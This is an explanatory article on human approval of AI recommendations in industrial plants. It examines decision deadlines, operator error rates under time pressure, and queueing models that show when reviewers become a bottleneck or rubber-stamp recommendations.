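# Human Review of Industrial AI Recommendations: Review Speed, Safety and the Limits of Human Approval

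## What human review of industrial AI is meant to do

Factories, refineries, power grids and waterworks run on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Their owners have been adding AI models to these systems. The models learn from a plant's past measurements or from simulations, and recommend actions such as closing a valve, stopping a machine or shedding load (cutting off some electricity customers to keep the rest of the grid running). Acting on a wrong recommendation can wreck equipment or hurt people, so companies often require a qualified person to approve each recommendation before it is carried out.

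Human approval of AI recommendations takes expert time, and one obvious way to reduce that time is to pay for faster review. Whether faster review keeps the safety benefit of human approval depends on what that benefit is, which is less obvious than it seems.

### From the sensor to the valve

A chemical plant, for example, separates liquids by boiling them in a tall vessel called a distillation column. Sensors on the column measure temperature, pressure and flow. A local controller reads them continually and adjusts a steam valve to hold a setpoint, the target value an operator has entered. The same readings go to screens in the control room, where operators watch them, and to a historian, the database of the plant's past measurements. An AI model usually gets its data from the historian. It computes what the column is likely to do next, or how it could run better, and a recommendation appears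 on a screen, such as cutting the steam by 3%. The operator checks it against the other readings and anything else they know about the day, then accepts or refuses it. If the operator accepts, the new setpoint goes to the local controller, which moves the valve. A recommendation about worn machinery goes to a maintenance engineer instead and results in a work order.

Approval therefore happens only after the model makes a recommendation and before the setpoint changes. It gives weak protection against faults that enter earlier. If a temperature sensor has drifted, the recommendation and the reading on the operator's screen are both wrong in a consistent way, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault.

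Engineers often describe this chain with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners listed established and potential uses of AI at each level.

| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valve motors and other devices that touch the process | Data for training models and for spotting deviations |
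| 1: local controllers | Controllers that regulate one process, cell or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operators' screens for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
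| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Workflow, threat detection, analysis of plant data alongside business data |

Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Human approval applies mostly at levels 2 and 3, where a recommendation appears on a screen before it reaches a machine. A model inside a level 1 controller may act before anyone could read its output.

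### Days, minutes, seconds

Maintenance recommendations usually leave plenty of time for human review. The agencies' worked example is a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. An engineer who receives such a forecast can check the vibration history, send someone to inspect the generator, and wait for next week's readings. The plant loses little if the right engineer is away for a few days. The risk in the example is the financial loss from replacing a machine too early.

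Adjusting a running process takes less time. Evonik, the German chemicals company, reported in November 2026 on COMPAS, a system in use at its Oxeno business's sites in Marl and Antwerp. One application is the production of 1-butene, a raw material that the plant must separate from a mixture of very similar molecules, which takes a lot of energy. The project team simulated more than a million operating states and trained models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. Within seconds, a dashboard shows the operator which operating mode would be most efficient under current conditions, and the operator decides. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications. The advice becomes outdated as the raw material changes, so the operator presumably has minutes to decide, though Evonik gives no deadline and a slow decision mostly wastes steam.

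A grid fault can leave operators no time to act. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after voltage rose and generators disconnected themselves one after another. Grid operators can lower voltage by connecting large coils called shunt reactors, which Spain's operators switched by hand. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the timings in its briefing on the official investigation, *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. The first of three large losses of generation came at 12:32:57, and by 12:33:21 Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Manual switching was too slow to connect the remaining reactors in those 24 seconds.

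The investigators found several interacting causes, none involving AI. But an AI system that recommended connecting the reactors at 12:32:57 and then waited for human approval would have faced the same limit. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the investigators now want the reactors to be controlled automatically. Hazardous plants have long handled their fastest dangers in a similar way, using a safety instrumented system, an independent automatic system that brings equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit.

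### Who acts first

The usual terms for human review distinguish whether the person or the machine acts first, and datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, defines them. With a human in the loop, an AI recommendation takes effect only after a person approves it, as with COMPAS. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The portal adds a third term, human in command, for a person who sets the system's purpose and limits and can suspend it but does not follow each decision.

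Engineers call control closed-loop when the system's output changes the equipment directly, without anyone approving each action. A person may or may not be monitoring the system.

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia has such a loop. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) put several AI agents in direct control of the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. It trained them on a simulator of the plant, checked their reliability, and introduced them in three phases through the existing control system, so that the plant's own safety functions stayed in place. In early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and 10% to 15% less amine, the solvent that removes the acid gases. Operators stepped in by hand much less often, but they still do so sometimes, which makes this a closed loop with people on it.

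At Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, the control-system maker Honeywell demonstrated an intermediate arrangement, a platform that makes recommendations and also takes some decisions for the operator (*Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026). These accounts come from suppliers and owners describing their own projects, so the performance figures deserve some discount, but the accounts are better evidence of the human's role. At Marl a person approves advice about saving steam, while at Fadhili the AI runs a unit that handles toxic gas, with prior testing and automatic protection as safeguards. Evidently, companies do not decide whether to require human approval by hazard alone.

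### What a signature is supposed to add

Owners hope, first, that human approval will give them a second chance to catch errors. To catch them, the reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the model, such as a second sensor or a call to someone standing beside the pump, and enough time to use it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating. Grading is very different from refinery work, but in both, reviewers have less time for each check as the number of checks in a fixed period grows.

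Reviewers also supply context that the model lacks. They may know that a maintenance crew is working on the line that the AI recommends repressurising, that a valve sticks in cold weather, or that a delivery is late. These facts may not appear in the sensor data. Reviewers therefore need to know the plant and its conditions that day. An outside specialist hired for speed may lack this knowledge, even if they understand the chemistry better than the plant's own staff.

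A less visible purpose of human review is to keep operators in practice, because someone has to run the plant when the AI fails. CISA and its partners count keeping operators trained among the benefits of a human in the loop. Operators get that practice only if they check the recommendations rather than just clicking "approve". This purpose is in tension with how suppliers sell these systems. Honeywell, for example, promotes its Ruwais platform partly as a way for less experienced operators to run a plant with a veteran's knowledge. That may well help on an ordinary day, but a reviewer who relies on the system for expertise is badly placed to notice when it is wrong.

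The last and most contested of the four purposes is answerability, meaning that if a named person approved an action, somebody must explain it. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when a lift injures its passengers, the law can hold a manufacturer or maintenance company responsible even though no human approved the lift's movements. He also repeats the criticism that a human overseer can serve as a scapegoat who deflects blame from the company. This objection is strongest where the reviewer could not really have refused. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a survey of such failures by the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a case in Poland, where employment advisers had formal power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories of support. Some local managers discouraged or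 forbade overrides, which left their advisers responsible for decisions they had no real authority to change.

Researchers have tried to turn these needs into a general test. Faas and colleagues summarise earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others, in which an effective overseer has the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (a reviewer must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. The list does not include time as a separate item, but the EDPS adds it as a duty of the organisation, which seems right because reviewers seldom set their own workload.

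### An invented plant

At a hypothetical chemical plant, an AI makes 6 recommendations an hour, day and night. Of these, 2% are wrong, meaning that a competent reviewer with the facts would reject them. The review time, which is how long a competent check takes excluding any wait in the queue, averages 8 minutes. The decision deadline, the latest moment at which an approval or rejection can still change the outcome, is 20 minutes after the recommendation. Someone must also choose a timeout default, which determines whether the plant carries out or holds a recommendation that nobody has reviewed by the deadline.

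The plant produces 144 recommendations a day, about 3 of them wrong, and checking them takes 48 minutes of every hour. One reviewer on duty could just manage this. The reviewer would see a wrong recommendation about once every eight hours and, if errors fall at random, would see none in 38% of eight-hour shifts. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

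### The bottleneck and the rubber stamp

Review can fail by being too slow. Recommendations queue, sound ones miss their deadlines, and the plant loses the benefit of the AI or suffers a fault that the AI had detected. Review can also fail through rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations without a check that could have led to rejection. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence. Management can also cause rubber-stamping. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the EDPS also describes, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits. But their performance targets rewarded the number of demands issued, and many employees passed them on without proper review.

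The two failures are hard to fix because the easy remedy for each causes the other. Suppose the example plant expands and its AI makes 9 recommendations an hour. At 8 minutes per check, a single reviewer would need 72 minutes to review each hour's recommendations, so the queue would keep growing. If a manager limits each check to 5 minutes, the load falls to 45 minutes an hour and the queue clears. But the miss rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer approves, probably rises, and no screen in the control room displays it. Now suppose the manager of the original plant, where the AI makes 6 recommendations an hour, worries about careless approvals and requires a written justification for each one. If this lengthens each check to 12 minutes, the reviewer again needs 72 minutes for each hour's recommendations, and review becomes a bottleneck.

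*Queue & AI* (2026) combines both failures in a mathematical model of workflows in which people check AI output. In this model, a queue stays stable only while λm < C, where λ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, m is the average human attention each task requires, including rework caused by errors that slip through review, and C is the attention available. Suppose the original plant's reviewer cuts the check from 8 minutes to 2, which frees 36 minutes an hour. Suppose also that the full check would have caught every wrong recommendation, the short one catches none, and each miss takes the staff five hours to repair. At 0.12 wrong recommendations an hour, repairs would take up all 36 minutes saved, even before counting damage or injury. These are extreme assumptions, and a good 2-minute check would do better. But a manager who measures only review time would miss the time spent on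 repairs.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy AI agents, does not let companies handle extra work by shortening each check. The company sets a maximum load per reviewer, and when the work exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers.

### What "faster" can mean

A supplier who promises faster review may be offering any of three different things. One is a shorter wait before review begins. With a second reviewer on duty, or a better way of routing recommendations to whoever is free, the expert starts sooner and still spends 8 minutes on the evidence. This costs wages but doesn't weaken the check.

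A buyer cannot tell from a shorter review time alone whether reviewers are working more efficiently or checking less. A display that puts the relevant trends beside the recommendation might cut a review from 8 minutes to 5 because the reviewer no longer has to search for data. Pressure from a supervisor might save the same 3 minutes by leading the reviewer to approve the recommendation without looking at the data.

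The third is earlier warning, which lets review start sooner without requiring the reviewer to work faster. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, Honeywell (2025) piloted an assistant that forecast five events in a coking unit, on average 12 minutes before an alarm, and operators used that time to correct the process. In the invented plant, 12 more minutes would extend the deadline from 20 minutes to 32, so a recommendation could wait 24 minutes for a reviewer and still get its full check. But an earlier forecast generally relies on less evidence, so the share of wrong recommendations may rise above 2%. Honeywell does not report the number of false forecasts at Port Arthur, and five successes are too few to show whether earlier forecasts are wrong more often.

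Earlier warning could in principle help even with faults that unfold in seconds. ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage variations in Spain to 10:30 on the day of the blackout, two hours before the collapse, which is ample time for a person to decide to hold more equipment ready. The right decision is harder to identify. During the half hour before the collapse, the grid was oscillating, voltage at times fell too low, and operators had good reason to disconnect some of the shunt reactors they would soon need.

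## How long a person has to decide, and how errors rise as time runs short

The invented plant's 20-minute decision deadline is the process safety time minus the time taken to detect the fault and correct it. Process safety time is the time from a dangerous fault to the harmful event if nothing intervenes. Suppose a vessel loses its cooling and would exceed its safe pressure 30 minutes later. The AI takes 2 minutes to detect the fault and display a recommendation. After approval, moving the valve and waiting for the pressure to start falling takes another 8 minutes (separate from the 8 minutes that a competent check takes). That leaves 30 − 2 − 8 = 20 minutes for both the wait for a reviewer and the review itself.

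Analysts can easily forget to count the time a plant takes to respond to an operator's action. The *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual for estimating human error, gives the example of operators who must cool and depressurise a system. They can start the cooldown quickly, but the system typically takes much longer to reach the target temperature and pressure, and analysts have to count all of that time.

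### Where the 30 minutes come from

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe how their engineering firm, Amec Foster Wheeler, estimates process safety time. They take the gap between the alarm setting and the value at which the hazard occurs, and divide it by the speed at which the measurement is changing:

process safety time = (hazard value − alarm value) / rate of change

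Nobody knows exactly when a vessel or compressor will fail, so one firm uses the equipment's design limit as the hazard value. One of its compressors has an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute (an invented rate), operators would have 10 minutes between the alarm and the limit. Real rates change as a fault develops, so the firm then simulates the fault and corrects the estimate.

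Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to a distillation column in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics, and simulated three faults: an overheating compressor, rising column pressure and falling liquid level. EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, recommends giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. All three faults developed much faster than that, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm could not count as effective protection against any of them.

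Their formula starts the clock at the alarm, whereas the international standard they quote, IEC 61511, starts it at the failure. An engineer who counts from the failure must therefore subtract the time the AI takes to notice it, which counting from the alarm already excludes. Confusing the two starting points would change the deadline by 2 minutes at the invented plant. With a slow leak that the model took 20 minutes to recognise, it would be the difference between a 22-minute deadline and a 2-minute one.

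The 20-minute deadline also contains no safety margin. If the true process safety time is 25 minutes, the last safe moment to approve is at 15 minutes. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017), William Bridges, who runs a process safety consultancy, recommends that the operator's allowed response time usually be half the process safety time or less. The operator must diagnose the problem, make the change and get to safety within that time. Under that rule, the invented plant would have at most 15 minutes for the review and the valve movement together, so 20 minutes is best treated as an upper limit.

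### Counting the operator as a layer of protection

Chemical companies have long estimated how reliably a person acts in time. In a layer of protection analysis, they list the barriers between a fault and an accident, estimate the probability that each one fails when needed, and multiply these probabilities by the frequency of the fault. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), by the safety consultancy exida, gives an example in which a plant loses its cooling water once every two years. The process design fails to prevent trouble 1 time in 100, the operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 5, the relief valve fails 7 times in 100, and the escaping material catches fire 3 times in 10. The result is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.000021 fires a year, or one in about 48,000 years. Without the operator, it would be one in about 9,500 years.

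Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. It accepts that a company may achieve 0.01, but no better, if it has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking that these work. A company that claims a probability below 0.1 must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system, and design and test it accordingly. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for inspectors last updated in 2020, uses the same 0.1 threshold but leaves specialists to assess the operator's reliability.

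In exida's version, the failure probability of 0.1 applies only if the operator has ample indication that something is wrong, training in the correct response, more than 20 minutes to carry it out, and no duties that take them away from watching the process. If a plant does not meet these conditions, exida gives it no credit, which means a failure probability of 1. For 0.01, the operators must also have drilled a small set of responses until they are automatic, which exida says few process plants achieve. Even 0.1 may be too optimistic, because safety alarms tend to sound during major upsets, when many other alarms are sounding too. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion.

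The minimum times in circulation look inconsistent, partly because people measure different intervals.

| Source of the rule | What it measures | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Allowed response, control room only | More than 5 minutes |
| Bridges | Allowed response, with work out in the plant | More than 10 minutes |
| A company that exida cites | Process safety time | 10 minutes |
| exida | Time to carry out the shutdown | More than 20 minutes |
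| EEMUA 191, as cited by Akintoye and Harrow | Operator's response time | 20 to 30 minutes |

Under Bridges's half rule, a 10-minute response needs a process safety time of 20 minutes, which removes some of the disagreement but not all of it. The invented plant's 20 minutes would comfortably satisfy Bridges's minimum but fall just short of exida's.

Multiplying the probabilities also makes sense only if the layers fail independently. Bridges therefore does not credit an operator with catching a problem that the same operator caused, because whatever led to the first mistake, such as fatigue, overload or a faulty instruction, is probably still there. An alarm also adds nothing if it depends on the same control system as another layer.

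### What drills can prove

A company that relies on its operators has to show that they respond in time. Bridges starts with a short troubleshooting guide for each alarm, which tells operators how to decide whether the alarm is real, find the cause and fix or bypass it. Operators then practise with the guide until they finish in time more than nine times in ten. Maintaining that rate may take one drill per operator per alarm per year. The company records the results and has them audited, typically after the first year and then every five years. Bridges allows a site to switch to expert judgement after a year or two of drills, though he ranks it as the weakest form of validation and the site's own data as the strongest.

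If every drill succeeds, it takes 29 drills to be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.1, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 0.01. A plant with 20 operators, each drilling a given alarm once a year, would reach 29 drills during the second year and 299 after about 15 years. By then many of the operators would have left, and the plant would probably have replaced the AI model. These figures also hold only if people respond in a drill as they would on an ordinary night shift, when nobody has told them to expect an alarm.

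### SPAR-H: a tenfold penalty for a third less time

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people fail at a task under given conditions, such as when an operator has 12 minutes instead of 20. A single failure probability of 0.1 does not account for that difference in time. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC and published in 2005.

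SPAR-H starts with a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do, and 0.001 for action, such as operating the right switch. The analyst then multiplies each rate by factors for eight conditions, including stress, training and available time. For diagnosis, the time factor is 1 if the operator has about as long as the task normally takes, and 10 if they have only about two thirds of that. If they have too little time to diagnose the problem at all, the analyst treats failure as certain. Extra time can reduce the error rate to a tenth or a hundredth of the base rate, but only if the operator has more than 30 minutes, so the reduction would not apply to the invented plant.

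Suppose a recommendation at the invented plant waits in the queue for 14 minutes and 40 seconds, leaving the reviewer about 5.3 minutes instead of the usual 8. The diagnosis error rate rises from 1% to 10%. The plant's AI makes about 1,050 wrong recommendations a year. If the reviewer missed these at the same rates, they would approve about 10 a year with 8 minutes for each review and about 105 with 5.3 minutes.

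These numbers are less well supported than they look. SPAR-H's developers say they did not benchmark the method against experimental or operating data from the nuclear industry. Its main report does not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, which *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* set out to do. Most of them trace back to THERP, an older method of the same kind, so agreement between the two methods does not independently confirm the numbers.

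This weakness is common. A draft data report for the NRC, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, counts about fifty methods worldwide for estimating human error. They write that many of the conventional ones lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to make regulatory decisions less reliable. It is plausible that errors rise as time runs short, as SPAR-H assumes, but its factor of exactly 10 and the sudden jump between one time category and the next are there for the analyst's convenience.

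### Running out of time and getting it wrong

IDHEAS-ECA draws on a much larger collection of human error data, from plant operations, simulators and laboratory experiments. It also separates two failures that SPAR-H runs together. One is that the person does not finish in time, with probability Pt. The other is that the person gets it wrong despite having sufficient time, with probability Pc. The overall probability of failure is

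P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

To find Pt, the analyst needs to know how much completion times vary. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory analysed how long nuclear operators took to complete control-room actions in earlier simulator experiments. A lognormal distribution fitted the times best, with most crews finishing close to the median and a few taking far longer. The laboratory proposed using the estimated time as the median and setting the shape parameter, which controls the spread, to 0.28. The NRC offers this method as an option. With that value, 5% of crews take more than 1.585 times the median.

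Applying the same curve to the invented plant's 8-minute check gives the last column below. (It treats the average as the median, which makes little difference here.)

| Minutes left for the check | SPAR-H: diagnosis error rate | IDHEAS-ECA: chance the check is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The two columns describe different events, so the larger numbers on the right do not mean that IDHEAS-ECA is the more pessimistic method. They do show why it is a mistake to plan around the average review time. A reviewer who has exactly that long left will fail to finish half the time. For 99% of checks to finish in time, the reviewer needs about 15 minutes for each, so a recommendation with a 20-minute deadline can wait only about 5 minutes in the queue, not the 12 minutes suggested by subtracting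 the 8-minute average.

The shape parameter of 0.28 describes how much times vary when trained nuclear crews carry out control-room actions, and the NRC warns that times may vary more for work outside the control room. Times for checking an AI's advice may also vary more, since one recommendation might need a glance at two trends and the next a phone call to the maintenance crew. If the shape parameter were 0.56, the chance of missing a 20-minute deadline with no wait would rise from 0.05% to about 5%. The plant can check this with little effort by recording its own review times for a few months and looking at the slowest ones.

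The NRC calculates Pt as if people work at their normal pace. A reviewer with 5.3 minutes left will often hurry, and the NRC accounts for this in Pc. To calculate Pc, it starts with a base error rate for each mental step and increases it using weights for adverse conditions. A sense of urgency doubles the error rates for noticing the relevant information and for understanding it. If people rush and skip their own checks as a result, the error rate is multiplied by 10 for noticing and by 2 for understanding.

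Suppose the base error rate is 0.001 for noticing the relevant reading and 0.01 for understanding it, both values from the NRC's tables for moderately complex tasks. The method multiplies each base rate by 1 plus the sum of each weight's excess over 1. Urgency and rushing together therefore raise the first rate by a factor of 1 + 1 + 9 = 11, to 0.011, and the second by a factor of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, to 0.03. The combined chance of error rises from about 1.1% to 4.1%, slightly less than a fourfold increase, compared with tenfold in SPAR-H. The exact ratio depends on the base rates chosen, and some weights in IDHEAS-ECA still rest on judgement, such as the one for poor work scheduling, which three experts estimated. Even so, it seems reasonable to expect rushing to multiply errors several times over, though the estimates seem too uncertain to settle whether the factor is 4 or 10.

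A supervisor who enforces the deadline therefore lowers Pt but raises Pc. Anyone can estimate Pt by counting late reviews, while Pc is much harder to observe.

### Checking an answer instead of finding one

All these methods describe a person who sees signs of trouble and works out what to do, whereas a reviewer of AI recommendations starts with a proposed answer. A correct answer should save time, because confirming a cause is usually quicker than searching for one. But the reviewer has to resist a wrong answer, so the error rates for ordinary diagnosis are probably too low for that case.

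IDHEAS-ECA has no category for AI advice, but it does cover bad information. If a source could be unreliable and the staff probably recognise this, the base error rate is 0.05 for understanding the situation and 0.05 for deciding what to do. If key information is misleading or inaccurate, each rate is 0.3, and the chance of at least one error is about a half. A confident but wrong recommendation could belong in either category, depending on what the reviewer believes about the AI. With three wrong recommendations a day, a reviewer would approve roughly one every three days at the lower rates, and one or two every day at the higher rates. These figures are a reason to measure the miss rate directly, since nobody has calibrated the rates for AI recommendations.

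The same tables suggest that reviewers should spend some of their time looking for confirming data. The NRC gives a weight of 30, for both understanding and deciding, to procedures that fail to tell staff to look for confirming data when the data they have may be misleading. It gives a weight of 10 to a lack of training in seeking confirmation before dismissing critical data. A sense of urgency has a weight of only 2 for understanding. If these weights are roughly right, a reviewer who has 8 minutes but no instruction to consult an independent sensor is worse off than one who has slightly less time and a clear rule to do so.

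The 0.1 failure probability used for an operator's response to an alarm does not apply to reviewing AI recommendations either. HSE's page cites EEMUA 191's advice that the procedure for each safety alarm should be simple, obvious and invariable. AI recommendations vary, and a reviewer may need to refuse one that looks just like yesterday's. A figure of 0.01 is even less suitable, because achieving it depends on practising a response until it is automatic, and a reviewer who approves automatically is no longer checking the recommendation.

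The risk also depends on how often dangerous recommendations arrive. HSE uses failure probability per demand for systems that have to act no more than about once a year, and dangerous failures per hour for those that act more often. The invented plant's reviewer faces a wrong recommendation about 1,050 times a year. Most would presumably waste some steam or stop a pump unnecessarily. If one in a thousand were dangerous, the reviewer would face about one a year and, at a miss rate of 0.1, would approve one about every ten years. If one in ten were dangerous, the reviewer would approve about ten a year, too many for any company to defend human approval as its main protection.

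Approving a wrong recommendation can also start an accident, not just fail to stop one as missing an alarm does. HSE's guidance for inspectors explicitly excludes tasks in which the operator's failure would be the initiating event. Under Bridges's rule on independence, a company cannot count on the reviewer who approved a bad valve closure to notice its effects, so it needs another person or an automatic system to do that.

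The average review time hides how long the most important checks take. The NRC says that sorting out conflicting information can lengthen a task, and a wrong recommendation is likely to conflict with other information. Suppose sound recommendations take just under 8 minutes to check and wrong ones take 14. Because only 2% are wrong, the average is still 8 minutes. With 12 minutes left after the queue, a reviewer would fail to finish about 7% of ordinary checks but, on the same curve, about 70% of the checks on wrong recommendations. Most of those unfinished checks do no harm if the system holds the recommendation when time runs out, but if it carries the recommendation out by default, the plant will act on most of its AI's mistakes before a competent reviewer has finished checking them.

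## How many reviewers are needed, and when they become a bottleneck

The longer a recommendation waits for a reviewer, the less of the invented plant's 20 minutes is left for the check. The wait depends mainly on utilisation, the share of reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up. One reviewer with 48 minutes of checks arriving each hour has a utilisation of 48/60 = 0.8.

At a utilisation of 0.8, a reviewer has an average of 12 spare minutes an hour but cannot save idle minutes for later. If nothing arrives between 9:00 and 9:20 and then three recommendations arrive together, each needing eight minutes of review, the last waits 16 minutes. Backlogs also clear slowly, because new work arrives while the reviewer deals with the old. The reviewer reduces the backlog by only 12 minutes of work each hour, so five waiting recommendations, or 40 minutes of work, take more than three hours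 to clear.

### The wait for a single reviewer

The average wait has a simple formula if recommendations arrive at random, independently of each other, and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short and a few are very long.

Call the average wait W minutes. Each recommendation spends W minutes waiting and 8 in review, and one arrives every 10 minutes, so on average (W + 8)/10 recommendations are in the system at any moment. A new arrival has to wait for all of them, at 8 minutes each. (The one already under review counts in full, because an exponential review that has lasted a while still has 8 minutes to go on average.) Therefore

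W = 8 × (W + 8)/10 = 0.8 × (W + 8)

and W is 32 minutes. The general version is

mean wait = utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × mean review time

As utilisation nears 1, the denominator nears zero and the wait grows without limit. The total time, wait plus review, averages 40 minutes and is also exponentially distributed, so the chance that a decision takes longer than 20 minutes is e^(−20/40), or 61%. This table shows the same calculation for other workloads, with one reviewer and 8-minute checks.

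| Recommendations an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait (minutes) | Decisions later than 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 22% |
| 4.5 | 0.6 | 12 | 37% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 32 | 61% |
| 6.75 | 0.9 | 72 | 78% |
| 7.125 | 0.95 | 152 | 88% |

Going from 6 recommendations an hour to 6.75 means one extra every 80 minutes, and it more than doubles the wait.

The 61% figure applies if the reviewer works through every recommendation in order, including those already past their deadline. If the system removes each one the moment it expires, even halfway through a check, the reviewer has more time for the rest and the late share falls to 24%. About 34 recommendations a day still get the timeout default instead of a person's decision.

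### A second reviewer, or one who is twice as fast

Two reviewers who share a queue have a utilisation of 0.4 each. A new recommendation waits only if both are busy, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.4² / (1 + 0.4), or 23%. When both are busy, they finish 15 reviews an hour between them while 6 new recommendations arrive, so a recommendation that has to wait does so for an average of 1/(15 − 6) of an hour, or 6.7 minutes. The average wait across all recommendations is 23% of that, or 1.5 minutes.

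| Arrangement | Utilisation | Mean wait (minutes) | Decisions later than 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 8-minute checks | 0.8 | 32 | 61% |
| Two reviewers with separate queues, 8-minute checks | 0.4 | 5.3 | 22% |
| Two reviewers sharing a queue, 8-minute checks | 0.4 | 1.5 | 12% |
| One reviewer, 4-minute checks | 0.4 | 2.7 | 5% |

When reviewers specialise, for example when one takes all the electrical work and the other all the chemical work, each has a separate queue. One reviewer can then sit idle while work piles up for the other, and the share of late decisions nearly doubles.

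The 4-minute reviewer has the fewest late decisions, but the table measures only time, and a shorter check may miss more errors. Adding a second reviewer around the clock takes at least four or five more full-time people, before allowing for holidays and sickness, because each post must be covered 168 hours a week.

Most of the 12% comes from long checks rather than queueing. If check times are exponentially distributed, 8% of checks last longer than 20 minutes even when they start at once, and hiring a third or fourth reviewer would not shorten them. The 8% is probably too high. If check times varied as little as the times trained nuclear crews take for control-room actions, fewer than one in a thousand checks would last that long.

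One reviewer would be too few for this plant even if review times varied less. For any distribution of review times, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait as the formula above multiplied by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its mean. Bartolucci and Vivo's *Queue & AI* bases its results on this formula. Exponential times have c = 1, so the factor is 1. With the nuclear crews' spread, the factor is 0.54 and the mean wait is about 17 minutes. If every check took exactly 8 minutes, the mean wait would still be 16 minutes, leaving 4 minutes for an 8-minute check.

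### What an upset does to the queue

All of these figures are based on the assumption that recommendations arrive independently, but in a plant they often don't. One failed pump disturbs the temperature, pressure and level in everything connected to it, and an AI that monitors them all may produce ten recommendations where it would normally produce one.

For irregular arrivals, Bartolucci and Vivo use Kingman's approximation, which replaces the factor (1 + c²)/2 with (a² + c²)/2, where a measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary, as c does for review times. Random arrivals have a² = 1. If a² were 4, the average wait for the single reviewer would rise from 32 minutes to about 80.

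Even that is an average over calm and busy periods, and a designer should look at the busy ones directly. Suppose ten recommendations arrive at once and each check takes exactly 8 minutes. Two reviewers can finish only four of them within 20 minutes. Finishing all ten would take five reviewers, whose average utilisation over the year would be 0.16. Few owners would pay for that, and those who did would have to justify having about four reviewers idle most of the time. Wrong recommendations are also presumably more common during an upset, because the model has less data on the plant in that state.

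The nearest thing to field evidence on bursts comes from alarms, which compete for the same operator's attention. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives EEMUA 191's limits as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports a looser limit of 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage in the long run, and attributes it to EEMUA 191 and two standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. A table from the control-system supplier Emerson gives fewer than 12 an hour as a typical target and 18 as the level at which a plant should act. These numbers are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the guides, so they are better treated as warnings than as measured limits of human ability.

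Many plants exceed even these limits. Reising and Montgomery (2005) studied 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, and only about a third had no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation.

The invented plant's AI produces one recommendation every ten minutes, the same rate as EEMUA's limit for alarms. An operator who receives both at that rate, and spends 2 minutes on each alarm, has 48 minutes of review and 12 minutes of alarm work an hour. Utilisation is then exactly 1, and the queue never reaches a stable length. A company that assigns review to the control-room operator therefore has to count the operator's other work, which on most shifts includes phone calls, permits and paperwork as well as alarms.

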